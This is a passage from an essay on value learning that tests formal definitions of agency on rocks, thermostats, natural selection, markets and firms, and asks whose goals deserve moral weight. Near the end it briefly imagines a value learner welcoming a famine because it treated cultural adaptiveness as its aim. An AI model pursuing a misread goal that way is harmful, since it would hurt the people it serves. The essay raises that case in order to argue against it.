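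Developers can do more if they record who made each comparison. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes grouping people with similar priorities and learning a separate way of acting for each group. A college chatbot that did this could tell only poorer students about grants. This works for advice, which can differ between students, but some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A college with one information leaflet would still have to combine the groups' preferences, and someone would have to choose the rule for doing so.

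Comparisons reveal only β multiplied by the difference in value, as they did for tea and coffee. Averaging the two groups' values seems a natural rule, and it would favour the grants by 2.0 to 0.8 if the figure of 10 for poorer students is right, but that figure assumes they are no steadier in their choices than anyone else. If they were instead more careful raters, with a β of 10 and a difference in value of only 1, their comparisons would look exactly the same, and averaging would favour general advice by 0.8 to 0.2. Developers could find out which is true by asking the students how they expect to pay for college, but not by collecting more comparisons.

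## Formal tests for agency, tried on rocks, thermostats, evolution and markets

Two people could accept List's conditions for a group agent and still disagree about whether a stock exchange has desires. Several researchers have tried to replace that kind of judgement with a calculation or experiment that a value learner could in principle run itself. This section applies their tests to a rock that happens to block a pipe, a thermostat, natural selection, a market and a firm. A good test should at least accept the firm and reject the rock. These researchers discuss rocks and thermostats but say little about evolution or markets, so most results for those two have to be derived from the tests' definitions.

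### An agent description against a device description

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a sum. An observer records what a system senses and does, and then calculates how probable that record is under two kinds of description. A device description is a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. If the observer starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives

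P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the record averaged over all the agent descriptions considered, and D is the same average for device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle that they steered around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule could depend only on the triangle's last move and on what was in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible responses each, or about 280 trillion rules. The agent descriptions had only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for any rate of lapses. The results are negative log likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

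| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to a balloon favours the agent description over the device description by more than 900 to 1. The roundabout route took 66 steps instead of the 36 needed, but the agent description still scored better. The path that changed direction had an agent score of 30.3 under a model in which goals can change. With a fixed goal, the score was 92.1, and the device description would have scored better. A value learner that assumes fixed goals could therefore mistake an indecisive person for a device.

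The verdict that the wall-following triangle is a device is less secure than it looks, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals tested. Orseau and colleagues admit that one is tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but the device description only had to beat goals that involved balloons. The formula also allows only two options, agent or device. It therefore gives a device a probability of 92 per cent for the random path, even though guessing every move with equal odds would have scored 138.6, better than either description.

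Orseau and colleagues also informally classify three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is borderline, because the device description, "heat when it is cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, even when it only reacts to the board without looking ahead, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights.

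The rock in the pipe produces a tie. Suppose a system faces the same situation every day and has two options, one of which serves the supposed goal. If it takes one option *k* times in *T* days, the formulas from the grid experiment give the same probability for both descriptions:

A = D = *k*! × (*T* − *k*)! / (*T* + 1)!

where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. A rock that could stay or shift, and stays for 100 days, gets 1/101 from each description. The river that runs left on 8 days out of 10 gets 1/495 from each, and so does the tea drinker. All three therefore have a 50 per cent chance of being an agent. This is at least more honest than fitting a reward function to the river and never considering the alternative. To break the tie, the observer needs varied situations. If the office kept moving the tea and the woman went to a different cupboard each time, "she wants tea" would soon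 predict her better than a rule about cupboards.

The device description predicts natural selection better. In the population of cooperators and defectors, the rule that each type grows in proportion to its offspring predicts every generation, while the goal of high mean fitness predicts the wrong winner. A market also looks like a device, because "sell to the highest bidder" predicts who gets the medicine without the weights that a goal would require. The fast-food chain is probably an agent, because it changes its prompts, prices and menu as costs and tastes change, and the goal "raise revenue" explains many responses that a device description would have to list separately.

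These verdicts depend on how the observer penalises complicated descriptions. If a device can be any computer program, it can contain a planner and a goal, so an agent description can beat the device descriptions by only a limited margin. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising programs for their running time. But an agent description's planning time would not be penalised, so everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest handicapping agent descriptions to compensate. The verdict on borderline cases such as the thermostat will depend on the handicap chosen.

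### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's test is based only on what a system actually does. A rock of the right size blocks a pipe as well as any agent could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects.

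Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

| Chance of going where it meant to (*p*) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Cheese if it heads right | Cheese if it heads left |
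|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

An experimenter changes *p* or *q*, gives the mouse enough trials to notice, and watches whether its policy changes. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to heading left when the cheese moves, or when the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would not change its behavior in either case.

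Further experiments identify the goal. If the experimenter makes cheese equally likely on both sides, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choices stop affecting its position, it also has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. This is a promising way to separate ends from means, the problem that arose with Alice and her vegetables.

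Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents always choose the best response and that experimenters can change every relevant part of the world in ways the agents notice. Making all those changes may be feasible in a software simulation, but it is impossible in a national economy.

Two of the procedure's failures matter for value learning. The procedure can classify a person and a robot as a single agent if they share a goal, which is a problem because a value learner is supposed to share its user's goal. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model of the mouse, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal, mistaking a means for an end.

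Leaving out variables also makes the verdict on markets uncertain. When a model omits a decision but includes its effects, the procedure labels the effects as decisions. Suppose an observer records only the price of tin and the amount sold. If buyers became less sensitive to price, traders would settle on a different price, so the procedure would label the price a decision. Once the observer includes each trader's offers, the procedure attributes the decisions to the traders instead of the market.

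### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who had known about the wiring would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Training adapts to the environment, but the finished policy is frozen and usually does not adapt.

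They regard this as an insight as well as an inconvenience, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. They add that a search for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the creation process. By this standard, the rock could also pass the test if a plumber had cut it to fit the pipe.

The concession may also make natural selection count as an agent. Suppose a hospital ward replaces one antibiotic with another. A bacterium with no defence against the new drug dies without adapting, just as the thermostat keeps heating or cooling regardless. But after enough generations most bacteria on the ward will resist the new drug, so the bacteria together with the process that created them have adapted. They also pass the further experiments. If resistance stopped affecting survival, selection would no longer change how common it was when the ward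 changed drugs. The procedure could therefore record resistance as a decision and leaving descendants as its goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, come close to accepting this. They compare a person who puts on a coat in the cold with a species that evolves warmer fur, and treat both as adaptation at different speeds. They also borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others.

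A test for agency could exclude selection by requiring foresight. A thermostat's designers can change the design before anyone gets cold, and a person can change plans when told that the ice has got worse, but selection responds only after some bacteria have died. However, a strict requirement of foresight might also exclude Kenton's mouse, which may learn by trial and error, even though a mouse can surely want cheese.

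A value learner could instead exclude the creation process and count only changes that the system itself makes during its existence. If it included the creation process, it could identify energy or descendants as the goal of the woman who buys diet cola for its taste, because people would probably not have evolved to like sweet plants if those plants had always been poor in energy.

A learner that traces a thermostat back to its creation process reaches people, whose wishes may well count, but if it traces those people back in the same way, it reaches natural selection. Kenton's definition does not distinguish these two steps, so someone would have to tell the learner when to stop.

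### How well a goal predicts an action

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict an action by supposing that it serves a goal than by guessing at random. The prediction comes from the choice formula, with β set to whatever value fits best:

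MEG = average of [ln P(action, given the goal) − ln(1 / number of options)]

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and heads towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. Scores add up over decisions, so the maximum for ten choices between two options is about 6.9. Doubling the reward for cheese doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

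MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal about something it cannot affect, because every policy then gives the same expected reward and the goal doesn't help predict the system's actions. A weathervane points reliably into the wind but cannot change it, so it scores 0 for any goal about the weather. This rules out some silly attributions, but it doesn't rule out attributing a goal to the river. The river affects which channel is full, so it scores 0.19 for the goal "the left channel is full", the same as the mouse.

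The rock scores even higher. If the modeller gives it two options, staying and moving, and it always stays, it gets the maximum score of 0.69 for keeping the pipe blocked. Kenton and colleagues' objection to Orseau's test therefore applies to MEG as well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system with perfectly predictable behaviour gets the maximum score if the goal can be about its own actions, and they suggest treating the score as evidence that depends on the chosen variables. They also accept that a system's score can change with its circumstances, and that testing it under altered conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to find its real goals.

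MEG also doesn't distinguish between systems that promote a goal and systems that work against it. A mouse that always avoids cheese gets the same 0.69 as one that always finds it. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection always lowers mean fitness, so it would get the maximum score for pursuing higher mean fitness. A value learner would certainly need the simple repair that MacDermott and colleagues mention, making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

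Another of their theorems compares means and ends. If an action affects a distant target only through something in between, the action is at least as goal-directed towards the thing in between as towards the target. For example, if eating affects how many descendants someone has only through the energy in the food, energy scores at least as high as descendants. This should discourage a learner from attributing evolution's supposed goal to people, but it does not help the learner see that a dental patient wants healthy teeth rather than treatment for its own sake. If sitting in the dentist's chair affects her teeth only through the treatment, treatment will score at least as high as healthy teeth.

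MacDermott and colleagues tested a program that had to cross a grid to a goal square without stepping on a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. When the program acted well but made 10 per cent of its moves at random, it scored 2.4 for the reward it was meant to pursue. A search through other possible rewards found one that scored 26.1, so the intended goal was not the best fit. When they made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but the best-fitting reward still scored about 35. The program always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better.

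The thermostat scores up to 0.69 for each decision because it turns the heat on when it is cold and off when it is warm, exactly as someone who wanted a steady temperature would. A market and a firm would both score above zero for suitable goals. The firm makes more decisions among more options, so it could reach a much higher total, but a busy market could too.

### Reading beliefs into a machine

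Another approach is to examine what happens inside a system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a complete description of a machine's internal states, inputs and outputs. An observer then tries to assign a belief about some hidden condition to each internal state, and a goal to the machine. The machine counts as an agent under that interpretation if its beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires whenever it receives an input, and its outputs are always the best ones given its beliefs and the goal.

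The example comes from a decision problem published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as its confidence that a hidden condition holds. Suppose the number is 0.5. One signal raises it to 0.648 and the other lowers it to 0.12, as Bayes' rule would. If the second signal arrives twice in a row, the number falls to 0.12 and then to about 0.105. This is below 0.1188, the threshold at which a different action becomes best, and the machine switches to that action.

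The test is very easy to pass because the beliefs do not have to be true, and neither the hidden condition nor the reward has to exist outside the interpretation. If a machine's next state depends only on its current state and input, an observer can say that it is certain of its own internal state and wants to do whatever it does in that state. This interpretation passes both checks, so a rock, a thermostat, a market or a firm would pass if modelled as such a machine.

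Natural selection can pass the check on beliefs in a less trivial way. Suppose 10 per cent of the bacteria on a ward are resistant. They leave three times as many descendants as the others on days when the ward uses a drug, and half as many on days when it doesn't. After a day with the drug, the resistant share is

0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%

Now imagine a statistician who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the ward uses the drug on 60 per cent of days, and a 90 per cent chance that it uses it on only 20 per cent. After one day with the drug, she raises the first probability to

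0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

The two figures also match after a day without the drug, when both fall to about 5 per cent. They match because selection and Bayes' rule both multiply each share by a number and then rescale the total to 1. An observer could therefore read the share of resistant bacteria as the ward population's belief about how often the hospital uses the drug, but the match does not show that the bacteria believe anything.

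McGregor and colleagues prove that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, using only its outward behaviour. They attribute to the system a picture of the world and a condition for success, then ask whether it acts to make success as likely as possible. They also prove that a goal and a set of beliefs can single out a system's exact behaviour if and only if that behaviour involves no randomness. For a system without randomness, the trivial goal of doing exactly what it does is enough. A random system mixes several fixed ways of behaving, each of which would succeed just as often, so no goal and set of beliefs can single out the mixture.

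McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to behavioural tests such as Orseau's. Orseau and colleagues can partly answer it, because they compare goals with devices and can give far-fetched goals little weight. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework cannot rank readings by usefulness. They suspect that a better theory would account for limits on a system's memory and other abilities, which would make some readings less plausible than others.

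### Balls, valleys and optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint proposes a wider category, the optimising system, which does not require an agent. The system includes both the thing being optimised and whatever optimises it, such as a house and its builders. It tends to move from many starting points, called its basin, towards a much smaller set of target states. Flint illustrates the edge of a basin with a ball that rolls to the middle of a valley from anywhere inside it, but not from outside.

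To apply the idea, an observer chooses a system, a target and a basin, and checks whether the system reaches the target from most of the basin. A thermostat and its room pass, since the room returns to about 20 degrees whether it starts warm or cold. The prisoner's dilemma population passes because any starting mixture that includes some defectors ends up almost entirely defectors. A market passes if prices return to the same level after a disturbance, and a market with several equilibria has several basins. The rock passes only if the water would push it back into place when something knocked it loose.

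This comes close to the definition of an optimisation process, and it suits natural selection well. It would be a poor test of whose goals to serve, because the ball passes it. Kenton and colleagues also object that it does not specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. *Defining optimization*, a page about research on the foundations of agency, reports that optimising systems still have no accepted formal definition.

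### Newer definitions

Several definitions of agency from 2025 and 2026 explicitly exclude systems that only optimise. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting effect on its environment, track the environment's state, and pursue adaptable goals through multi-step planning. A thermostat fails because its target is fixed, and natural selection fails because it does not plan. Under the definition in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a system that lacks any one of five required elements is not an agent, even if it optimises very capably.

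*A Matter of Time* (2026) approaches the question from biology. It does not count a system as goal-directed if outsiders assigned its goal or if it merely settles into equilibrium, which would exclude the thermostat, the ball and a market price that settles where supply meets demand. For full agency, the system must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings by using some form of anticipation of its own, which natural selection lacks. The rule about assigned goals might wrongly exclude a firm, though, since its founders gave it its purpose.

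*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test, devised by Chiappetta and Mahari, that draws on American case law about intent. They grade AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. A system has foresight if it predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions in later decisions, so this criterion would distinguish the bacteria from the hospital managers who choose the drugs. But grading these qualities takes more judgement than computing a likelihood.

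*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular and can mistake mimicry for agency. It proposes a necessary condition based on how a system processes information. Such a condition could rule out rocks, but meeting it would not prove that a system was an agent. Reinforcement learning has no agreed theory of agency. Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (2026) summarises a talk by Mani Hamidi, who thinks evolutionary theory cannot supply one and recommends looking to thermodynamics and the physics of how things persist.

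### Where the tests disagree

In this table, a dagger (†) marks a verdict that the researchers themselves gave. The others follow from applying their definitions to the examples above.

| Test | Rock in a pipe | Thermostat | Natural selection | Market | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Even odds | Borderline† | Device | Device | Probably an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues, system alone | No† | No† | No, for a single bacterium | Depends on the variables | Yes† |
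| Kenton and colleagues, with creation process | Only if someone shaped it to fit | Yes† | Yes | Depends on the variables | Yes |
| MacDermott and colleagues (MEG) | Up to the maximum | Up to the maximum | Above zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Biehl and Virgo | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Yes, for beliefs about the drug | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially |
| McGregor and colleagues | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† |
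| Flint | Only if water pushes it back | Yes, with its room | Yes, in the prisoner's dilemma | Yes, if prices return | Yes, if it recovers from setbacks |

The tests disagree most about the rock. Kenton and colleagues reject it as an agent because they ask what it would do if the world were different. It can still score full marks on MEG, which measures only how well a goal fits what the rock does. Settling the disagreement would take a change in the rock's circumstances, such as a wider pipe, rather than more observations of the same kind. A value learner that could only watch would therefore struggle to use Kenton and colleagues' test, which is the better one. It would have to look for natural experiments, such as a change in the price of tea or the closure of a bus route.

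The disagreement about natural selection is harder to settle by experiment. Everyone can agree that the bacteria on the ward will become resistant to a new drug and that no bacterium planned it. The tests differ on whether adaptation across generations counts as an agent's adaptation, which is partly a choice about how to use the word "agent". Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness scores likewise partly reflect the modelling framework. A designer who wants to exclude selection can use the version of Kenton's test that omits the creation process, but it will probably also exclude many frozen AI policies.

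The firm does well on every test, including those the thermostat fails. If a value learner gave weight to everything that passed, it would count the fast-food chain's goal of more revenue alongside the cashier's wish to keep the job.

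## Whose goals deserve weight

Step 3 of the argument is that a value learner should give weight to the goals of anything that has goals, which would include the fast-food chain's goal of higher revenue. Few philosophers accept a rule this general, but one philosopher's formula comes close to it.

### A utility function for every object

Preference utilitarians think we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, whoever has them. Economists who formalize this start with a list of people and what each one wants. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) tried to formalize it for a purely physical world, where nobody supplies the list. He used worlds like the Game of Life, in which an object is just a pattern of squares, and looked for a way to infer each pattern's preferences.

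His method treats every possible goal as a hypothesis about the object. If *x* is the object and *u* is a utility function, which scores each possible history of the world, Bayes' rule gives

P(*u* | *x*) = P(*x* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*x*)

P(*u* | *x*) is the degree to which *u* counts as the object's goal. P(*x* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted *u* would have put *x* there. P(*u*) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the object, and is higher for simple goals. P(*x*) makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

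These terms rule out some silly goals. A rock adds to the disorder of the universe, but almost anything else in its place would too, so a chooser who wanted disorder would have no particular reason to pick the rock. A chooser who wanted exactly this rock would pick it, but that goal takes so long to specify that P(*u*) is tiny.

An object's welfare is the average of all the utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. The quantity to maximise is

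total = sum of P(*u* | *x*) × *u*(*h*) over all times, objects and goals

where *h* is the history of the world. An object does not have to feel, think or be alive to be included. Oesterheld expects the probabilities to do the work of such requirements. An object that wants nothing should get a high probability only for a utility function that scores every history the same, which never affects a decision.

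Oesterheld accepts that a physical world contains only objects, with no "true intentions" to discover, so his formula equates an object's goal with the goal of whatever would have chosen it. This works well for a thermostat, which someone who wanted a steady temperature would choose. It works less well for evolved organisms, because a chooser who wanted as many descendants as possible might well pick a human body, and the formula could then assign substantial probability to "descendants" as the human's goal.

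Suppose the formula gives a woman a 70 per cent probability of having the goals she would recognise as her own, and a 30 per cent probability of having the goal of more descendants. Deciding against another child raises her score on the first set of goals by 1 and lowers her score on the second by 3, so her welfare changes by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. By this measure, getting what she wanted makes her worse off, because the formula counts evolution's supposed goal as part of her welfare.

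Large numbers of simple objects could also outweigh people. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 0.9 probability of wanting a hotel on a beach, and would gain 1 from it. Together they contribute 900 in favor of the hotel. If each grain of sand has a one-in-a-billion probability of wanting to stay where it is, and would lose 1 by moving, a trillion grains contribute 1,000 against it.

Overlapping objects make the problem worse. Even ten squares contain 1,023 different patterns, since a pattern can include or omit each square. A woman, the same woman without her left shoe, and the same woman with her umbrella are three objects, and all three may get a high probability of wanting her to catch her train. A larger person would be part of more such objects and so might count for more.

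Oesterheld worried that "trivial agents with trivial preferences" could dominate the total. This is hard to check because the sum includes every possible goal and relies on a measure of simplicity that no program can compute. He offered the formula as a first step that others might revise or discard.

### Ten million thermostats and a mouse

Oesterheld drew on the work of Brian Tomasik, who has argued for years that simple systems may matter a little. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) illustrates the view that things matter because somebody cares about them. He begins with a lifeless universe, where nothing seems to matter. He then adds Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and suggests that it becomes good in some sense for the towers to go up. If Dorothy arrives and wants to prevent the towers twice as strongly as Chris wants to build them, preventing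 them becomes better.

It is hard to draw a line between systems that care what happens and systems that don't. Tomasik considers whether opening a window on a cold day violates the preference of a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees. He would give that preference extremely small weight, and thinks it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds.

Tomasik's main reason is that an animal resembles a very complicated thermostat, with sensors and responses that keep its body in a steady state. He sees the large differences between them as differences of degree. His *Do Video Game Characters Matter Morally?*, on Reducing Suffering, extends the argument to computer-controlled characters that plan routes and avoid injury. The philosopher John Searle had objected that if such descriptions are literally true, a falling stone wants to reach the centre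 of the earth, a conclusion Tomasik accepts.

However, a property can come in degrees and still be absent at the bottom of the scale. Wealth comes in degrees, but a man with one penny isn't slightly wealthy. Tomasik grants that we could set a threshold of thought, feeling and memory below which preferences don't count, but finds it more natural not to set one.

*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) argues that even people who think consciousness is all or nothing should allow some probability that a program trained by reward is conscious. That is reasonable for programs whose learning resembles an animal's. But if everything gets some probability of being conscious, including sand, then things that exist in large enough numbers can outweigh people.

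Tomasik is aware of the problem of numbers. He points out that a digital thermostat, with its buttons and small computer, is far more complex than a chemical bond, so bonds might deserve much less weight. For suffering, Reducing Suffering proposes roughly the following sum:

total suffering = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ

S₁ is how badly the first creature is doing by its own standards, and w₁ is how much that creature counts. For a game character that is being shot, S is high, since the character would give up almost anything to avoid it if it could choose, but w is tiny. Tomasik admits that he gives complex minds more weight because he is prejudiced in their favour, not because of any fact about how much they suffer. A value learner could perhaps estimate S from behaviour, but it could not learn from observation what w should be.

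Tomasik also notes that preference utilitarianism might require us to care about companies and nation states. He feels that he doesn't care about them apart from the people in them, but he is unsure whether he would still feel this way after reflection. He is more inclined to care about intelligent aliens without consciousness, perhaps because he finds it easier to imagine being one. A value learner shouldn't rely on how easily people can imagine being something, since they can also easily imagine being an object without goals, such as a cardboard triangle.

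### Feeling, welfare and a good of one's own

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Most philosophers think that pursuing a goal does not by itself make something a moral patient, but they disagree about what does.

The most popular criterion is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Tomasik reports that Peter Singer, once a leading preference utilitarian, now thinks only conscious experiences matter. Feelings and wants are hard to separate, though. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, feel pain but do not find it unpleasant, and Tomasik doubts such pain is very bad. If he is right, wanting pain to stop is part of what makes it bad.

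A second criterion is having a welfare, which means that things can go better or worse for the being. If welfare consists only of good and bad feelings, this criterion covers the same beings as sentience. If it consists of getting what one wants, a being with desires but no feelings could also have a welfare.

The broadest of the three is having a good of one's own. In 1978 the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued that being alive is enough for a thing to deserve some moral consideration. He thought pleasure and pain evolved to help some organisms stay alive, and saw no reason to limit moral consideration to those organisms. Paul Taylor developed a similar view in the 1980s. A tree feels nothing, but drought harms it and rain benefits it, whether or not anyone wants its timber or shade. Goodpaster also distinguished whether something counts from how much it counts, so a doctor could accept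 that bacteria deserve some consideration and still prescribe antibiotics to kill them.

John Basl argues that this criterion admits too much. A defender has to explain why drought is bad for a tree that doesn't mind it. The usual answer is that the tree's parts have purposes, because natural selection preserved them for what they do. But designers chose a tin opener's parts for what they do, so those parts have purposes too. If having such parts gives the tree a good of its own, then the tin opener also has one, which Basl thinks nobody should accept. One could reply that the tin opener's purposes belong to people, but farmers have bred wheat for their own purposes too, and drought still seems bad for wheat.

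This account of purposes has another awkward result when applied to people. If selection determines what a person's organs are for, and the person's good consists in those organs serving that purpose, then contraception is bad for anyone who uses it.

| | Sentient? | Has a welfare? | Has a good of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No | No |
| Market | No | No | No |
| Firm | Probably not | Only if desires without feelings are enough | Not on Taylor's view, but possibly if a purpose set by founders is enough |
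| Mouse | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn baby | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Natural selection fails all three because it is a process that living things undergo, not a living thing. Taylor thought that a species population has a good of its own, but selection can damage that good, as when defectors replace cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. Selection also works largely through early death. Tomasik notes that most wild plants and animals die soon after their lives begin, so anyone who gives weight to every organism's goals has a strong reason to oppose selection.

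The firm is the only disputed case. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if consciousness is purely physical, the United States is probably conscious, and a similar argument might apply to a large firm. Tomasik replies that if you asked the United States a question, some particular person would write the answer. Giving a firm separate weight also risks double counting. Suppose ten shareholders want higher drink prices and twelve customers want lower ones. If the firm counted as three more votes for higher prices, the shareholders would win 13 to 12, although the firm pursues higher prices only on their behalf.

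A learner that considers only goals would go wrong with babies. A newborn sucks, grasps and cries mostly by reflex, and would probably seem less goal-directed than a chess program. Babies later acquire goals, such as getting hold of the scissors, but fulfilling those goals is usually not the way to help them.

Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's distinction between the morality of humanity and the morality of respect. The morality of humanity is about promoting welfare, and the baby and the mouse both have a claim to it. The morality of respect limits how we may treat rational agents, who have authority over their own lives even when they are imprudent. A value learner should therefore keep the scissors from the baby, but it should not overrule an adult who wants another biscuit. Step 3 treats the baby and the adult simply as systems with goals,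 which leaves out the reason for treating them differently.

A designer could replace step 3 with a narrower rule that counts only the preferences of moral patients. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) lists the preferences of all moral patients as one possible target for an AI system. A learner following this rule would have to determine whether something is a moral patient before asking what it wants. It would exclude natural selection and markets, even if attributing a goal to them predicted their behavior well.

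### People who would follow a process

Some people think that a process should guide us. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance quickly. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord, sets out the movement's reasoning. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, in which matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture more of it, and traces the origin of life to this process. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains that accelerationists extend the idea to "life-like super-organisms, like countries or markets", and quotes their aim of following the "will of the universe" towards larger and more intelligent civilisations.

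The quotation marks around "will" suggest that the accelerationists do not think the universe literally wants anything. Their case is easier to defend as a prediction that civilisations which capture more energy will outgrow the rest, and a judgement that those civilisations are worth having. They also care about consciousness. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* quotes the claim that intelligent "zombies", meaning minds without consciousness, are not a worry because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage.

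That last claim could be true, but it undermines the appeal to the universe's tendencies. If zombies would be a bad outcome, the expected future is good because of the conscious beings in it, and the process matters only because it might produce them. A tumour also captures energy and uses it to multiply, and no one thinks that is a reason to help it. A thermodynamic tendency also doesn't determine how fast a change happens. Diamond tends to turn into graphite, but at room temperature the change is too slow to notice.

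The economist Robin Hanson makes a more practical argument about culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his view that "humanity's superpower is just natural selection", applied to our ability to copy one another's behaviour. This keeps producing progress only if there are enough different cultures and failing ones lose out. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he thinks this has stopped working because many cultures have merged into a few over the last few centuries, and famine and war now eliminate far fewer of them. Cultures still change, but little prevents them from changing in ways that will eventually ruin them.

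This is a serious worry for anyone who wants a culture to last. A community that values music but has no children and attracts no newcomers will eventually have no musicians. But the argument gives people a reason to care about adaptiveness only as a means of keeping what they value. A value learner could warn the community and help it respond. If it treated adaptiveness as the aim, it might welcome a famine for restoring selection pressure on cultures, though Hanson does not propose this.

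It also matters whose adaptiveness is at stake. Burning coal can help one country outcompete its neighbours while the warming harms them all.

### Hume, Huxley and Carlsmith

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Physics may show that matter tends to capture energy, and history may show that some cultures outlast others, but we can't conclude from either fact alone what we should do. The argument for serving processes openly supplies the missing moral premise in step 3, so Hume's point does not refute it. His point does mean that more evidence for steps 1 and 2 cannot make up for a weakness in step 3.

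The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, went further in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, arguing that society makes moral progress by combating what he called the cosmic process, not by imitating it. He agreed that our moral feelings had evolved, but observed that our immoral ones had too, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Evolution might explain how both tendencies arose without giving us any reason to prefer one.

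But Huxley's talk of combat can mislead. Selection has favoured parents who feed their children, and nobody should oppose feeding children. A learner that always worked against what selection favours would be taking its aims from selection just as much as one that always worked for it.

Hanson has also criticised people who worry about AI for wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds some of this criticism implausible, but thinks it points to a real problem. Many people who worry about AI argue that even a slightly wrong goal would lead to a worthless future if something powerful pursued it hard enough. Carlsmith replies that people's values differ too. For example, two people who agree about charity and theft might want completely different things if each could rearrange the galaxies. Someone who took the argument to its limit would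 trust only their present self, since reading a book might change them.

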